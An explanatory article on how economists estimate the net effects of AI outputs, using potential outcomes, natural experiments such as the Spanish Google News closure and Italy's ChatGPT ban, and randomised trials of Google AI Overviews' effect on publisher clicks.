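# Estimating the net effect of AI outputs that both help and harm

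## How the same AI output can help and harm

The net effect of an AI system is the sum of its gains and losses compared with what would have happened without it. Economists and regulators try to estimate this effect for search engines, chatbots and image generators, because a single output from one of these systems often benefits one person at another's expense. Their methods come mostly from causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with cause and effect, and most are older than the AI systems.

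Google's AI Overview, a short machine-written answer that appears above the ordinary search results and lists some of the web pages behind it, can both help and harm. By the middle of 2026, roughly two in five American searches on Google produced one, according to *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026). Suppose a reader asks when to prune a fig tree. The overview answers in two sentences, which saves the reader a few minutes, but the gardening site that published the advice loses a visit and the advertising money that goes with it. Another reader who asks the same question may find the site through the listed sources and visit it for the first time.

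Whether the site benefits depends on the *counterfactual*, which is what the same people would have done without the summary. The reader who closed the browser might have clicked on the gardening site, and the one who discovered it might have gone to a larger competitor. The net effect on the site is its visits with the summary minus its visits without it. Economists call it *substitution* when people use the summary instead of the page, which lowers demand for the page, and *complementarity* when the summary raises demand for the page, lowers the cost of producing it, or helps improve its quality. *Crowding out* occurs when the owner writes less or gives up because there are fewer visitors to offer advertisers. *Market expansion* occurs when people who would never have looked up fig trees ask about them and some read on, so the total amount of reading grows. All of these effects can occur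 at one site at the same time. The time readers save is a separate outcome, measured in a different unit.

### Ten users with two outcomes each

Statisticians describe the problem using *potential outcomes*. Every user has two, *Y*(1) with the summary and *Y*(0) without it. The effect on that user is *Y*(1) − *Y*(0), and the average effect is the mean of those differences. Here are ten invented users and the number of visits each would make to the gardening site in a month.

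| User | Visits without summary, *Y*(0) | Visits with summary, *Y*(1) | Effect | Saw the summary? | What a researcher records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | −3 | yes | 1 |
| B | 3 | 1 | −2 | no | 3 |
| C | 2 | 0 | −2 | no | 2 |
| D | 5 | 4 | −1 | yes | 4 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 0 | no | 1 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes | 0 |
| G | 2 | 3 | +1 | no | 2 |
| H | 0 | 2 | +2 | yes | 2 |
| I | 1 | 3 | +2 | no | 1 |
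| J | 0 | 3 | +3 | yes | 3 |
| Mean | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 | | |

The average effect is exactly zero, although the summary changes the behaviour of eight people out of ten. The average also does not show how many people lose. Outside an invented example, only the data in the table's last column would be available. User A saw the summary and made one visit. The four visits that A would otherwise have made never took place, so no log contains them. Hiding the summary from A next month would not recover them, because A would already know about figs.

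Average effects are easier to estimate than individual effects. The five users who saw the summary averaged 2.0 visits, and the five who did not averaged 1.8. The difference of 0.2 is close to the true average effect of zero. The comparison is reliable only to the extent that the two groups would have behaved alike under the same conditions, and most of the effort in this field goes into finding such groups.

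### Why the obvious comparisons fail

The easiest way to estimate an AI system's effect is to compare the periods before and after it arrived, using the earlier period as the counterfactual. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55 percent between April 2022 and April 2025, and that the company cut 21 percent of its staff. AI summaries may have crowded out some of that traffic, but Google made AI Overviews standard for American users only in May 2024, more than two years into the period, so the 55 percent fall also reflects whatever else changed over those three years.

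Wikipedia's traffic gives an idea of how large "everything else" can be. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) reports that the average English article received about 16 percent fewer monthly visits from search engines in the months after that launch than in the months before. The German versions of the same articles, whose readers mostly had no AI Overviews yet, received about 11 percent fewer.

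Comparing searches from the same weeks with and without a summary has another problem, which is that the two groups also differ in other ways. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked on a search result in 8 percent of visits to pages with an AI Overview and in 15 percent of visits to pages without one. But summaries appear more often for long queries and for questions, and someone with a question may want only a quick answer. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for features of the query such as its length, but they still decline to call it an effect of the summary.

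Randomisation removes the difficulty by letting chance decide who sees the summary, so taste, season and type of question cannot differ systematically between the groups. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) hid AI Overviews from a random part of their participants and found that the summaries cut clicks on ordinary results by nearly 40 percent. Randomised groups can still differ by luck. There are 252 ways to split ten users into two groups of five, and if chance had shown the summary to B, C, E, F and G, the researcher would have recorded 1.0 visits with it and 2.0 without, an apparent loss of half the site's traffic. Over all 252 splits the error averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.78 visits. With a thousand users in the same proportions, the standard deviation falls to about 0.07.

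A *confidence interval* shows how far off an estimate might be because of chance. Researchers calculate this range from the data using a rule that, over many repetitions of the study, would produce ranges containing the true value a stated share of the time, usually 95 percent. In large samples, the usual 95 percent interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value due to chance alone. Because the interval accounts only for chance, a before-and-after comparison on a million users yields a very narrow interval around a number that may be wrong.

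Researchers can seldom randomize which countries get a product. But a launch, a ban or a dispute between companies sometimes changes who has access for reasons that have little to do with the outcome, which creates a *natural experiment*. The usual analysis is *difference-in-differences*, which subtracts the change over time in a comparison group from the change in the exposed group. This can measure effects on whole markets over months, including how businesses react, which a short trial on individual users cannot. However, researchers have to assume that the two groups would have changed alike without the event.

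### What happened when Google News closed

Publishers complained about substitution long before AI Overviews existed. Google News, which started in 2002, shows headlines and a few lines of each story, with links to the newspapers. Publishers across Europe objected that Google was using their work without paying. According to the working paper *What Do News Aggregators Do?* (Calzada and Gil, 2016), the Spanish newspaper association AEDE lobbied for a fee on links with excerpts, and Spain's parliament made the fee compulsory. Publishers could not waive it, so none could gain an edge by letting Google use their excerpts for free. Google said the service could not cover its costs under the law and closed the Spanish edition on December 16, 2014. If Google News had been taking readers from the newspapers, those readers should have returned after the closure.

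Spanish news outlets lost visits after Google News shut down in Spain. The published version of *What Do News Aggregators Do?* (2020) estimates that daily visits fell by 8 to 14 percent. In a VoxEU column, *News aggregators and the reform of the copyright legislation in Europe*, Calzada and Gil explain that they compared 50 Spanish outlets with French and Italian ones, whose readers kept Google News throughout. The loss grew over the first six weeks. Sports and regional outlets had the largest declines, national papers had small ones, and business papers had no detectable decline.

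Athey, Mobius and Pal (2021), in *The Impact of Aggregators on Internet News Consumption*, studied the same closure through the browsing records of individual Spaniards. They paired 2,317 Google News users with 2,317 non-users who read similar news after the closure. Everyone then had the same means of finding news, so two people who read alike presumably had similar tastes, and any difference in their reading before the closure measures what Google News had been adding. This reasoning fails if Google News left its users with lasting habits. Partly for that reason, the researchers left the first three weeks after the closure out of the matching, and they saw no sign that the pairs' reading diverged later.

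Before the closure, the Google News users read about 22 percent more news pages than their partners (0.197 log points, standard error 0.019), with a 95 percent confidence interval of 17 to 26 percent. Some of that reading was on Google News itself. On the publishers' own sites, the gap was about 10 percent (0.096 log points).

That gain is the net of two opposite effects. Google News users opened more articles, by 0.288 log points, and fewer newspaper front pages, by 0.085, because a link takes readers past the front page, where publishers earn much of their advertising money. A newspaper could therefore gain visits and still lose revenue, although Calzada and Gil, who had some data on advertising, found signs that advertising revenue also fell after the closure. For the twenty largest publishers, the overall gap was 0.022 with a standard error of 0.023, an interval that runs from slightly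 below zero to about 0.07. For the smaller ones it was 0.263, or roughly 30 percent more page views. The bigger newspapers had been the main advocates of the law, but the loss of page views fell almost entirely on the small ones.

An American dispute gave an estimate with the same sign. In December 2009, during negotiations over a licence, Google News stopped carrying articles from the Associated Press, a news agency that American newspapers own jointly, for about seven weeks. Yahoo! News kept them. *Content Aggregation by Platforms* (Chiou and Tucker, 2017) compares where people went immediately after visiting each service. It distinguishes a "scanning effect", where readers skim the aggregator and stop, from a "traffic effect", where skimming leads them to visit the newspapers. After the removal, the odds that a Google News reader went on to a news site rather than some other kind of site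 fell by 28 percent relative to the odds for Yahoo! readers. Visits to Google News held up. Once Google had fully restored the articles, the odds rose by 96 percent between January and October 2010. A rise of only 39 percent would have undone the 28 percent fall, so something besides the articles probably changed over those months, which makes the estimate from the removal more reliable.

The evidence from Germany is weaker. In October 2014 more than 200 publishers refused Google's terms, so Google News showed only shorter excerpts of their articles. Calzada and Gil found no significant change in visits to these publishers overall, but an 8 percent fall for the outlets of one large group, Axel Springer. The publishers soon accepted Google's terms.

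### Why a summary is not a list of links

AI Overviews may not help publishers in the same way. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan point out that an aggregator mostly sends readers to pages, whereas a summary can give readers what they need without a click. There is some sign of this in the Spanish figures. Google News most closely reproduced the newspaper front page, a list of headlines with a few lines of each story, and front pages were the pages its users opened less often. An AI Overview reproduces the substance of the article, so it may reduce visits to the article itself.

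Summaries send little traffic to the sources they cite. Chapekis and colleagues found that people clicked on a cited source in about 1 percent of visits to pages with a summary. Summaries could make up for this if they led people to search more, but Agarwal and Sen saw no change in the number of searches over their two-week study. The effect on sources can be negative or positive. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that AI Overviews reduced search visits to English Wikipedia by about 5 percent, while Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, find that AI search complements Reddit discussions built on personal experience, which a summary cannot easily replace.

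A publisher may stay in Google's AI Overviews even if the summaries reduce its traffic. Since August 31, 2026, any site has been able to leave them without losing its place in Google's ordinary results. Liu searched for sites that kept their rank but dropped out of the summaries and found almost none after eleven weeks, even among some 22,000 sites that block AI companies' crawlers. When a site leaves, Google still shows the summary and cites another site instead. A cited site therefore gets a few more clicks than it would if it left, but it may get far fewer than it would if the results page had no summary.

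## Choosing whose outcome to measure and what to compare it with

Whether AI Overviews help a site they cite depends on whether the comparison is with the site leaving the summaries or with Google having no summaries at all. Researchers settle this by defining the *estimand*, the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate. It specifies whose outcome counts, what the world without AI contains, whether the effect is on one person or a whole market, and how long the study waits before measuring. Two studies of the same event can find effects of opposite sign without either being wrong if they differ on one of these points.

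### One marketplace with three net effects

A hypothetical website sells printable posters. Without AI, human designers sell 1,000 posters a month there at $20 each. The site then allows AI-made posters, priced at $10. The designers cut their price to $18 and sell 700 a month, while the AI-made posters sell 900. Of those 900, 300 go to people who would otherwise have bought a human-made poster and 600 to people who would have bought nothing.

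| | Without AI | With AI | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-made posters sold | 1,000 | 700 | −300 |
| All posters sold | 1,000 | 1,600 | +600 |
| Revenue from human-made posters | $20,000 | $12,600 | −$7,400 |
| Revenue from all posters | $20,000 | $21,600 | +$1,600 |
| Buyers' gain | | | +$5,000 |

The last row uses *consumer surplus*, which is the most a buyer would have paid minus the price. The 700 people who still buy human-made posters save $2 each, or $1,400 altogether. The 300 who switch save $10 each, but if they value the AI-made poster at $4 less than a human-made one, they gain $6 each, or $1,800. If the 600 new buyers value their posters at $13 on average, they gain $3 each after paying $10, or another $1,800.

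The net effect on the market is therefore a loss of $7,400 for human designers, a gain of $1,600 in total sales and a gain of $5,000 for buyers. A site that earns a commission on every sale has a reason to report the gain in total sales, and an association of designers has a reason to report the designers' loss. The three figures can't simply be added together, because $1,400 of the buyers' gain is money that designers lost by cutting their price.

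People who neither buy nor sell can also have a stake. For example, anyone may use open-source software for free, so a tool that changes how much of it programmers publish affects people who have never used the tool.

### Which world without AI

Researchers can no longer observe a country where nobody has generative AI, so studies examine narrower removals. Agarwal and Sen hid one feature, the AI Overview, and left the rest of Google unchanged. A regulator or a technical failure can make one model unavailable while its rivals keep running. A site can also ban AI-written material, as the programming site Stack Overflow did. *Unraveling the Impact* reports that the site's users then posted fewer answers, but longer and better-rated ones.

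Suppose the poster site bans AI-made posters, but a rival site still sells them at $10. Of the 300 buyers who had switched to AI-made posters, 200 move to the rival and 100 return to the human designers. The ban therefore raises human-made sales by 100. Using that figure as the effect of AI on designers would miss two-thirds of the 300 sales they lost.

On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ruled against ChatGPT on privacy grounds, and OpenAI cut off users in Italy until April 28. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, kept working. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) follows more than 36,000 software developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. It compares developers in Italy with those in Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the weekend of the ban and the four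 after it.

There was no clear effect on output overall. The chance that a developer did productive work in a public project on a given day, about 23 percent on average, rose by 0.6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval −0.9 to +2.1). Among developers with newer accounts it rose by 1.9 points, though that rise was just small enough to be explained by chance. Project owners also accepted more of these developers' proposed changes, and this result held up after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. Judging by accepted changes, ChatGPT had been holding beginners back, perhaps because they could not spot its errors. Experienced developers closed fewer issues (bug reports or requests for improvements).

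Other studies of the same ban found different effects. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), an earlier version that the 2024 paper replaced, examined software releases among some 8,000 developers. For those who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of a release on a given day halved from about 2.4 percent during the first two working days, then recovered. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban to four weeks after it. Productivity, measured as the number of new projects, code updates and proposed changes, fell by 6.4 percent during the ban. Developers also took up 8.4 percent fewer new programming languages. Beginners lost the most output, the reverse of the four-day result.

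The studies disagree partly because they measure different outcomes. If a developer works the same number of days but writes less on each one, Kreitmeir and Raschky count no change, while Bonabi and colleagues count a drop in productivity. The longer window also suits programming better, since a piece of work may take weeks, but it leaves more time for something other than ChatGPT to change in Italy and not in France.

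Evasion complicates all of these estimates. Italians could still reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Google searches about VPNs, measured on an index from 0 to 100, were 52 points above their expected level on the first working day of the ban and about 21 points above it over the week. Use of Tor bridges, unlisted entrances to a network that hides its users' locations, rose by about 10 percent. A study of the ban therefore averages over people who evaded it and people who lost access to ChatGPT, and the effect on those who lost access is larger than that average.

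Bonabi and colleagues cite a field experiment in which developers with Copilot completed about 26 percent more tasks. If ChatGPT raised output as much, losing it would cut output by about a fifth. For the average over all developers to fall by 6.4 percent, the ban would have had to cut off roughly three in ten of them. That is a large share for a chatbot that was four months old and still reachable by VPN, so either ChatGPT raised output more than Copilot did or the estimate is too high. Bonabi and colleagues tested for VPN use and for switching to other models and concluded that neither had much effect on their results.

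Evading a ban also takes time. Kreitmeir and Raschky's first paper attributed the missing releases to the hours developers spent getting around the block, which they would not have lost if ChatGPT had never existed. Removing a tool disrupts the routines people have built around it, and people who never had the tool do not face that disruption.

Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, found that during Italy's chatbot ban, analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies. Their October 2023 working paper reported that shares in the Italian companies most exposed to generative AI did about 9 percent worse during the ban than shares in the less exposed ones. Share prices depend on profits many years ahead, so the 9 percent gap probably partly reflects investors' fear that the ban would last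 or spread, and it cannot be read as the cost of four weeks without a chatbot.

Outages are a cleaner way to withdraw a model because they come without warning and end before most people can rearrange their work. In *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) used eight ChatGPT outages, lasting about two hours on average, that fell within American stock market hours between February and August 2023. Trading volume fell by roughly 10 percent, but only from about half an hour into an outage (Chong, *Generative AI and the stock market*). The delay suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to digest information, not to place orders. The fall was larger for companies that had just released news and among institutions than among small investors. In *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026), small investors' trading volume fell by 5.6 percent during outages.

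An outage can be used to estimate what users lose over the next couple of hours, given their habits and alternatives at the time. In 2023 many people had no second chatbot. By 2026 businesses often kept several, so losing one mattered less, except on days such as September 3, 2026, when three of the main services failed together (Ticong, 2026, *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*). Withdrawing the same model can therefore have a different effect three years later. Estimates of *marginal risk*, the risk an AI system adds to what people could already do with other tools, go out of date for the same reason.

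### One person or the whole market

Suppose the poster site hides AI-made posters from a random tenth of its visitors. In that group, 105 people buy a human-made poster, compared with 70 in an equally large group that sees all the posters. The 105 consist of 70 loyal buyers, 30 who would otherwise have switched to AI-made posters, and 5 who would pay $18 for a human-made poster but not $20. Scaled up to all visitors, the trial implies that designers lose 350 sales and $6,300 a month to AI.

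The true figures in the table are 300 sales and $7,400. The trial is properly randomized, but its participants shop in a market that AI has already changed. They pay $18 because designers have cut their prices to compete, so the trial overstates the number of lost sales and misses the revenue designers lost by cutting prices. It correctly measures the effect of showing AI-made posters to one more visitor while prices stay the same. The site needs that number to arrange its pages, but a government deciding whether to protect designers needs the 300 sales and $7,400.

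Finance is an extreme case. Lin, one of the outage study's researchers, told Chong about research in which hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned abnormal returns 2 to 4 percent a year higher than funds that did not. An abnormal return is the part of a return above what the market's overall performance would predict. Investors as a group cannot beat the market, because together they are the market, so if everyone adopted the tool, the average advantage would shrink to about zero. Any benefit would have to come from elsewhere, such as share prices that better reflect information about companies. Cheng and colleagues found that trading with the help of generative AI made prices more informative in this way in the long run.

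Markets also change as people leave them. Suppose a fifth of the poster designers quit after a year, and 150 of the loyal buyers can no longer find a style they like, so each loses $10 a month. Buyers' gain drops from $5,000 to $3,500. A trial that ended in the first month would have missed this.

### How long to wait

The sign of the effect changed within a single mathematics trial in Turkey. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues randomised nearly 1,000 high school students into three groups (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025). One group practised with an ordinary chat version of GPT-4, one with a tutor version that gave hints and held back the answers, and one with only its usual materials, such as the textbook.

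KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that, during practice, the students with ordinary GPT-4 solved 48 percent more problems correctly than the students without AI, and those with the tutor version solved 127 percent more. All three groups then took a test on the same topic without AI. The ordinary GPT-4 group scored 17 percent worse than the group that had practiced without AI, and the tutor group scored about the same as that group. Bastani and colleagues think that students had used the chatbot as a crutch.

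Practice scores measure what students can do with the chatbot, and the test measures what they can do once it is taken away. Which one matters depends on what the practice is for. Someone who will always have the tool might care mostly about assisted performance, but a school assigns practice problems so that students learn. A researcher who measured only practice scores would have recommended the version that did harm.

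Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024), in *AI Meets the Classroom*, found a similar result among 113 students in two programming courses at a Dutch university in spring 2023. They could not see who used ChatGPT, so they measured how closely each student's code resembled code that ChatGPT wrote for the same question. They then used the timing of ChatGPT outages to separate the chatbot's effect from differences in students' ability and care. Submitting more ChatGPT-like code did not detectably improve grades on the current question, and it lowered grades on later ones. This method could detect only students who submitted the chatbot's solutions, not those who asked it for explanations. In two laboratory trials, with 107 and 69 students, participants could use a chatbot either way, and access to it had no significant effect on a final test taken without it.

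A newer trial found gains that seemed to last. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. A random half could use AI. On a test immediately afterwards, which they took without AI, those students scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 percent. The researchers attribute 17 to 22 percent of that gain to cheating, since students in the AI group broke the test's rules more often. A week later, on a test where nobody broke the rules, the lead was 3.9 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval that just includes zero.

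The 7.2-point gain is the effect of being allowed to use AI, and about 30 percent of the students who were allowed to use it never did. For those who used it because they were allowed to, the researchers estimate a gain of 10.4 points. A college deciding whether to permit chatbots needs the smaller figure, because it can allow students to use AI but cannot make them. The larger figure is more useful to a student deciding whether to use one.

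The effect on essay scores reversed over the week, much as the effect on scores in Turkey did between practice and test. Graders rated the essays of students who had AI do the writing 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI. When the students who had used AI wrote again a week later without help, their essays scored slightly lower than those of the students without AI. Fewer than ten students were in the group that had AI do the writing, and they had chosen to work that way, so the result is only suggestive. Randomized experiments are better evidence. Contractor and Reyes found six that steered some learners towards explanations and hints and away from finished answers, and in four of them those learners did better on later tests.

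Contractor and Reyes also averaged 14 other studies of AI and learning and found a gain of 0.19 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.29. The average is less certain than this interval suggests because it combines different kinds of trials. Some compared AI with ordinary study, and others with human tutoring or active lessons. Some tested a specially built tutor, and others a publicly available chatbot. In some, students could also stop early, so part of the effect was a change in how long they studied. The average is therefore weak evidence of what would happen in a school that let its students use ordinary ChatGPT for a year.

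## Randomising who sees AI search summaries

Google can switch AI Overviews off for a random set of users, and Agarwal told Seufert in *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks* that it has presumably done so with millions of them. Outside researchers can't do this, so Agarwal and Sen wrote a Chrome extension that recorded people's searches and clicks and could change Google's results page as it loaded. For one group of users, it removed the AI Overview and moved the ordinary results up to fill the space, so the page looked like any other results page without a summary.

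### The participants and the three groups

Agarwal and Sen recruited Americans in January 2026 through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine, Chrome as their only browser, and their computer for more than filling in surveys. The researchers then used the extension to check each person's last 20 days of browsing, and excluded anyone with fewer than 10 visits to Google, 25 different sites or 10 active days. According to PPC Land, 3,710 people started the screening survey and 1,065 took part in the experiment. The researchers also removed 19 people who worked for Google rating search results.

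*AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) randomly assigned 396 people to a control group that saw Google as usual, 374 to a group for whom a browser extension hid the summaries, and 295 to a group that the extension sent to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, for every query. Each person took part for two weeks and earned a bonus for keeping the extension installed throughout. Agarwal and Sen's preregistered target was 1,500 people, but they also calculated that about 125 per group would be enough to detect a change of five percentage points in clicks. The shortfall therefore matters little for the main comparison but more for small effects and subgroups.

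More than 95 percent of people in the first two groups noticed no change to Google or were unsure whether anything had changed. That makes it unlikely that they clicked more because they had guessed what the researchers were looking for.

The extension did not alter pages where Google would not have shown a summary, so these searches serve as a check. If the two groups had clicked at different rates on such pages, the cause would have been something other than the summaries, such as a slower browser or chance differences between the groups.

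### What hiding the summaries changed

These are the results in the April 2026 draft, from 70,132 searches. Clicks are those that led to outside websites, not counting advertisements.

| | Summaries shown | Summaries hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Searches that trigger a summary** | | |
| Clicks per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no click | 72% | 54% |
| **Searches that do not** | | |
| Clicks per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
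| Searches with no click | 50% | 47% |
| **All searches** | | |
| Clicks per search | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Searches with no click | 60% | 50% |

On searches that trigger a summary, showing it cut clicks by 38 percent and made searches 33 percent more likely to end without a click. The differences on other searches are small enough to be due to chance. The click count includes clicks on links inside the summary, so the 38 percent drop already accounts for the visits that summaries send to websites. Agarwal and Sen report in an article on the study that those links supplied only about 8 percent of clicks.

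The June 2026 revision of *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) reports slightly larger effects, with a 39.8 percent fall in clicks and a 34.5 percent rise in searches without a click. According to PPC Land, the revision covers 68,089 searches and finds 0.37 clicks with AI Overviews against 0.62 without them, and 73 percent of searches ending without a click against 54 percent. Liu cites another randomised experiment, by Wang and colleagues, that also found a fall in clicks of about 40 percent.

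Both groups clicked on 0.02 advertisements per search, so Google's income from ad clicks on these pages did not visibly fall. However, there were too few ad clicks to detect a small change.

The loss came almost entirely from summaries at the very top of the page, where more than 80 percent of them appeared. Hiding a summary there raised clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search, and clicks on the first ordinary result nearly doubled, from 0.12 to 0.23. Hiding one lower down made almost no difference (0.68 clicks with the summary, 0.69 without). The experiment doesn't show whether moving summaries down would restore publishers' traffic, because the researchers randomised only whether people saw a summary, and Google chose its position. Google may put summaries lower on searches where people would click anyway. Even with the summaries hidden, people clicked more on searches where the summary would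 have appeared lower down (0.69) than on those where it would have appeared at the top (0.60).

The AI Mode group made even fewer clicks, 0.36 per search against 0.52 in the control group, but this comparison is much weaker. Many people uninstalled the extension or added another that forced Google back to a plain list of links, and the researchers counted both as dropping out. Randomisation makes groups alike at the start, but they can become different if people who dislike one version leave. Those who stayed in AI Mode may have been people who seldom click on links anyway. The AI Mode figure also counts a whole conversation as one search, which raises clicks per search, so the two distortions could work in opposite directions. Agarwal and Sen call this part of the study exploratory.

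### The effect on all searches

A publisher's total traffic depends on every search, including those without a summary. Google showed or would have shown a summary on about 42 percent of searches, and those searches lost an average of 0.23 clicks each. Multiplying the two gives a loss of about 0.10 clicks per search across all searches. People whose summaries were hidden made 0.64 clicks per search, so the summaries cut clicks by about 15 percent.

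Comparing all searches directly gives a larger fall, from 0.64 to 0.52, or 19 percent. Most of the gap between the two estimates comes from searches that never had a summary, on which the group with hidden summaries clicked slightly more. The extension did not change those pages, so the difference there is probably due to chance, and 15 percent is the better estimate. The fall would be larger if more searches had summaries. If 60 percent had them, it would be about 22 percent, assuming the newly affected searches lost as many clicks as the current ones.

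Summaries could still make up for the loss by leading people to search more. Among the 713 people in the first two groups who stayed for the full two weeks, those with summaries averaged about 98 searches and those without averaged 93. The standard error of the difference is 8.6, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 12 fewer searches with summaries to 22 more. An increase of 22 searches would be roughly enough to restore the lost clicks, so the finding of no change in searches is weak evidence on its own.

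Each person's total clicks are better evidence, because they already include any extra searching. Over the two weeks, people with summaries made about 16 clicks on searches that trigger one, compared with 23.5 for people without summaries, a gap of 7.6 with an interval from 3.6 to 11.5. Across all searches, the totals were about 51 and 60 clicks, again a fall of about 15 percent, though these totals are noisier.

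### Google's claim about better clicks

Google argues that the clicks it still sends are worth more. Reid (2025), Google's head of search, wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* that total clicks to websites had been "relatively stable" over a year and that quality clicks, where the user does not quickly click back, had risen slightly. She gave no figures. In April 2026 she said that AI mostly removes "bounce" clicks, where someone opens a page, picks up one fact and leaves (Search Engine Land's *Google's Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop*).

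The June revision found no sign that summaries removed mainly worthless visits. If they had, hiding the summaries would have brought those visits back and lowered the average quality of visits in that group. Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality* reports that in both groups about 4 in 10 clicks that opened in the same tab led back to Google, and about 18 percent of visits ended within ten seconds. Time spent on the sites did not differ significantly.

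The summaries would have prevented roughly 40 percent of the clicks in the group without them. If those extra visits had ended within ten seconds twice as often as the rest, 36 percent of the time rather than 18 percent, the group's average would have been about 25 percent, well above the 18 percent that the researchers observed. A smaller difference in quality could still have gone undetected. The extension also could not record purchases, and Sen told Seufert that Google might see a difference there or in a much larger sample.

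The stable total comes from a before-and-after comparison, and people may have searched more in the second year for other reasons. Google's more recent statements have the same weakness. In July 2026 Nick Fox, a senior vice president, wrote that AI features in search were sending websites billions of clicks every week (PPC Land). He did not say how many searches produced those clicks or how many clicks the same searches would have produced without the features.

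### Why searches with summaries differ from others

The best-known figures on AI Overviews come from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), in which Chapekis and her coauthors compared visits with and without a summary but did not randomise who saw one. People clicked in 8 percent of visits with a summary and 15 percent of those without. They closed the browser after 26 percent of visits with a summary and 16 percent of those without.

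Google answered that the study had a "flawed methodology" and a "skewed query-set" (MediaPost). It offered no evidence that the 68,879 searches, which 900 recruited adults made that March, were unusual. A stronger objection is that Google chooses which searches get a summary. Summaries appeared for 8 percent of searches of one or two words, 53 percent of searches of ten words or more, and 60 percent of searches beginning with a word such as "who" or "why". Google says it shows summaries where they add something to the ordinary results and where it has high confidence in their quality, but it does not publish the criteria (*Measuring Google AI Overviews*, 2026).

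Someone who searches for a bank by name will click through to its website whatever else is on the page, but someone who asks how many ounces are in a cup may find the answer in the excerpts under the ordinary results, even without a summary. In Agarwal and Sen's revised figures, summaries appeared for 53 percent of searches for information, 15 percent of searches for a particular site, and 6 percent of searches by people who wanted to buy or do something.

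The gap in clicks remained after Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for features of the query, but their model's estimates imply that it narrows as queries get longer. The odds of a click were about 50 percent lower with a summary for a one-word query, but only about 20 percent lower for a ten-word question with a noun and a verb. Long questions are the most likely to get a summary, so the average gap, 8 percent with a summary and 15 percent without, may overstate the effect on them. The researchers also had to rerun the March searches in April to see which produced a summary, and Google may have shown users something different in March.

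The experiment can separate the effect of summaries from differences between the searches that get them and those that don't. In the control group, people clicked 40 percent less on searches with a summary than on searches without one (0.38 against 0.63). In the group where nobody saw a summary, people still clicked about 8 percent less on the searches that would have had one (0.61 against 0.66). The searches did differ, but the summaries accounted for most of the gap. The simple comparison within the control group happened to give almost the same estimate as the randomised one, 40 percent against 38. Nobody could have known that without the experiment, and it may not hold for other periods or products.

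### What the experiment could not measure

The experiment hid summaries from 374 people, too few for any publisher to notice, so it estimates how summaries affect clicks while publishers keep writing the same pages. The estimate leaves out what would be lost if sites had less traffic for years and some closed or put up paywalls, leaving less to click on and less for Google to summarise. Estimating the effect on publishers' income would also require putting a price on the lost clicks, which a later section covers.

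The extension worked only on desktop computers. The loss of clicks may be larger on phones, where a summary can fill more of the screen and, as Chapekis and colleagues note, its sources may stay hidden until the user taps for more. The participants were also not typical Americans. Their average age was about 38, and hiding summaries raised clicks by more among people over 37 (0.32 per search) than among the rest (0.18), so an older population might show a larger effect. But the effect was also larger among people comfortable with AI tools, and people who do online studies for pay are probably more comfortable with them than most, so the effect might be smaller in the general population.

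Two weeks is too short to see habits change. Sen told Seufert that people might learn to scroll past summaries, which would make the measured effect an upper limit, or that Google might move towards AI Mode, which would reduce clicks further. According to *The AI Overview Just Swallowed the SERP* (a SERP is a search results page), Google has opened some summaries at full length since August 28, 2026, which pushes the first ordinary result off many screens. Agarwal and Sen tested the older version, which showed a short excerpt that people had to click to expand.

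### Whether users gain nothing

After the two weeks, the researchers asked participants how satisfied they were with Google Search, how good its information was and how easy it was to find things. Average ratings were about 4 out of 5 whether or not participants had seen summaries. Agarwal and Sen conclude that summaries take traffic from publishers without measurably improving search for users.

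The ratings can detect some changes, since the people sent to AI Mode rated their satisfaction more than a point lower. But being sent to AI Mode was a large and obvious change, and most people did not notice the removal of the summaries. Agarwal acknowledged to Seufert that a rating out of 5 after two weeks may miss small conveniences that people had forgotten.

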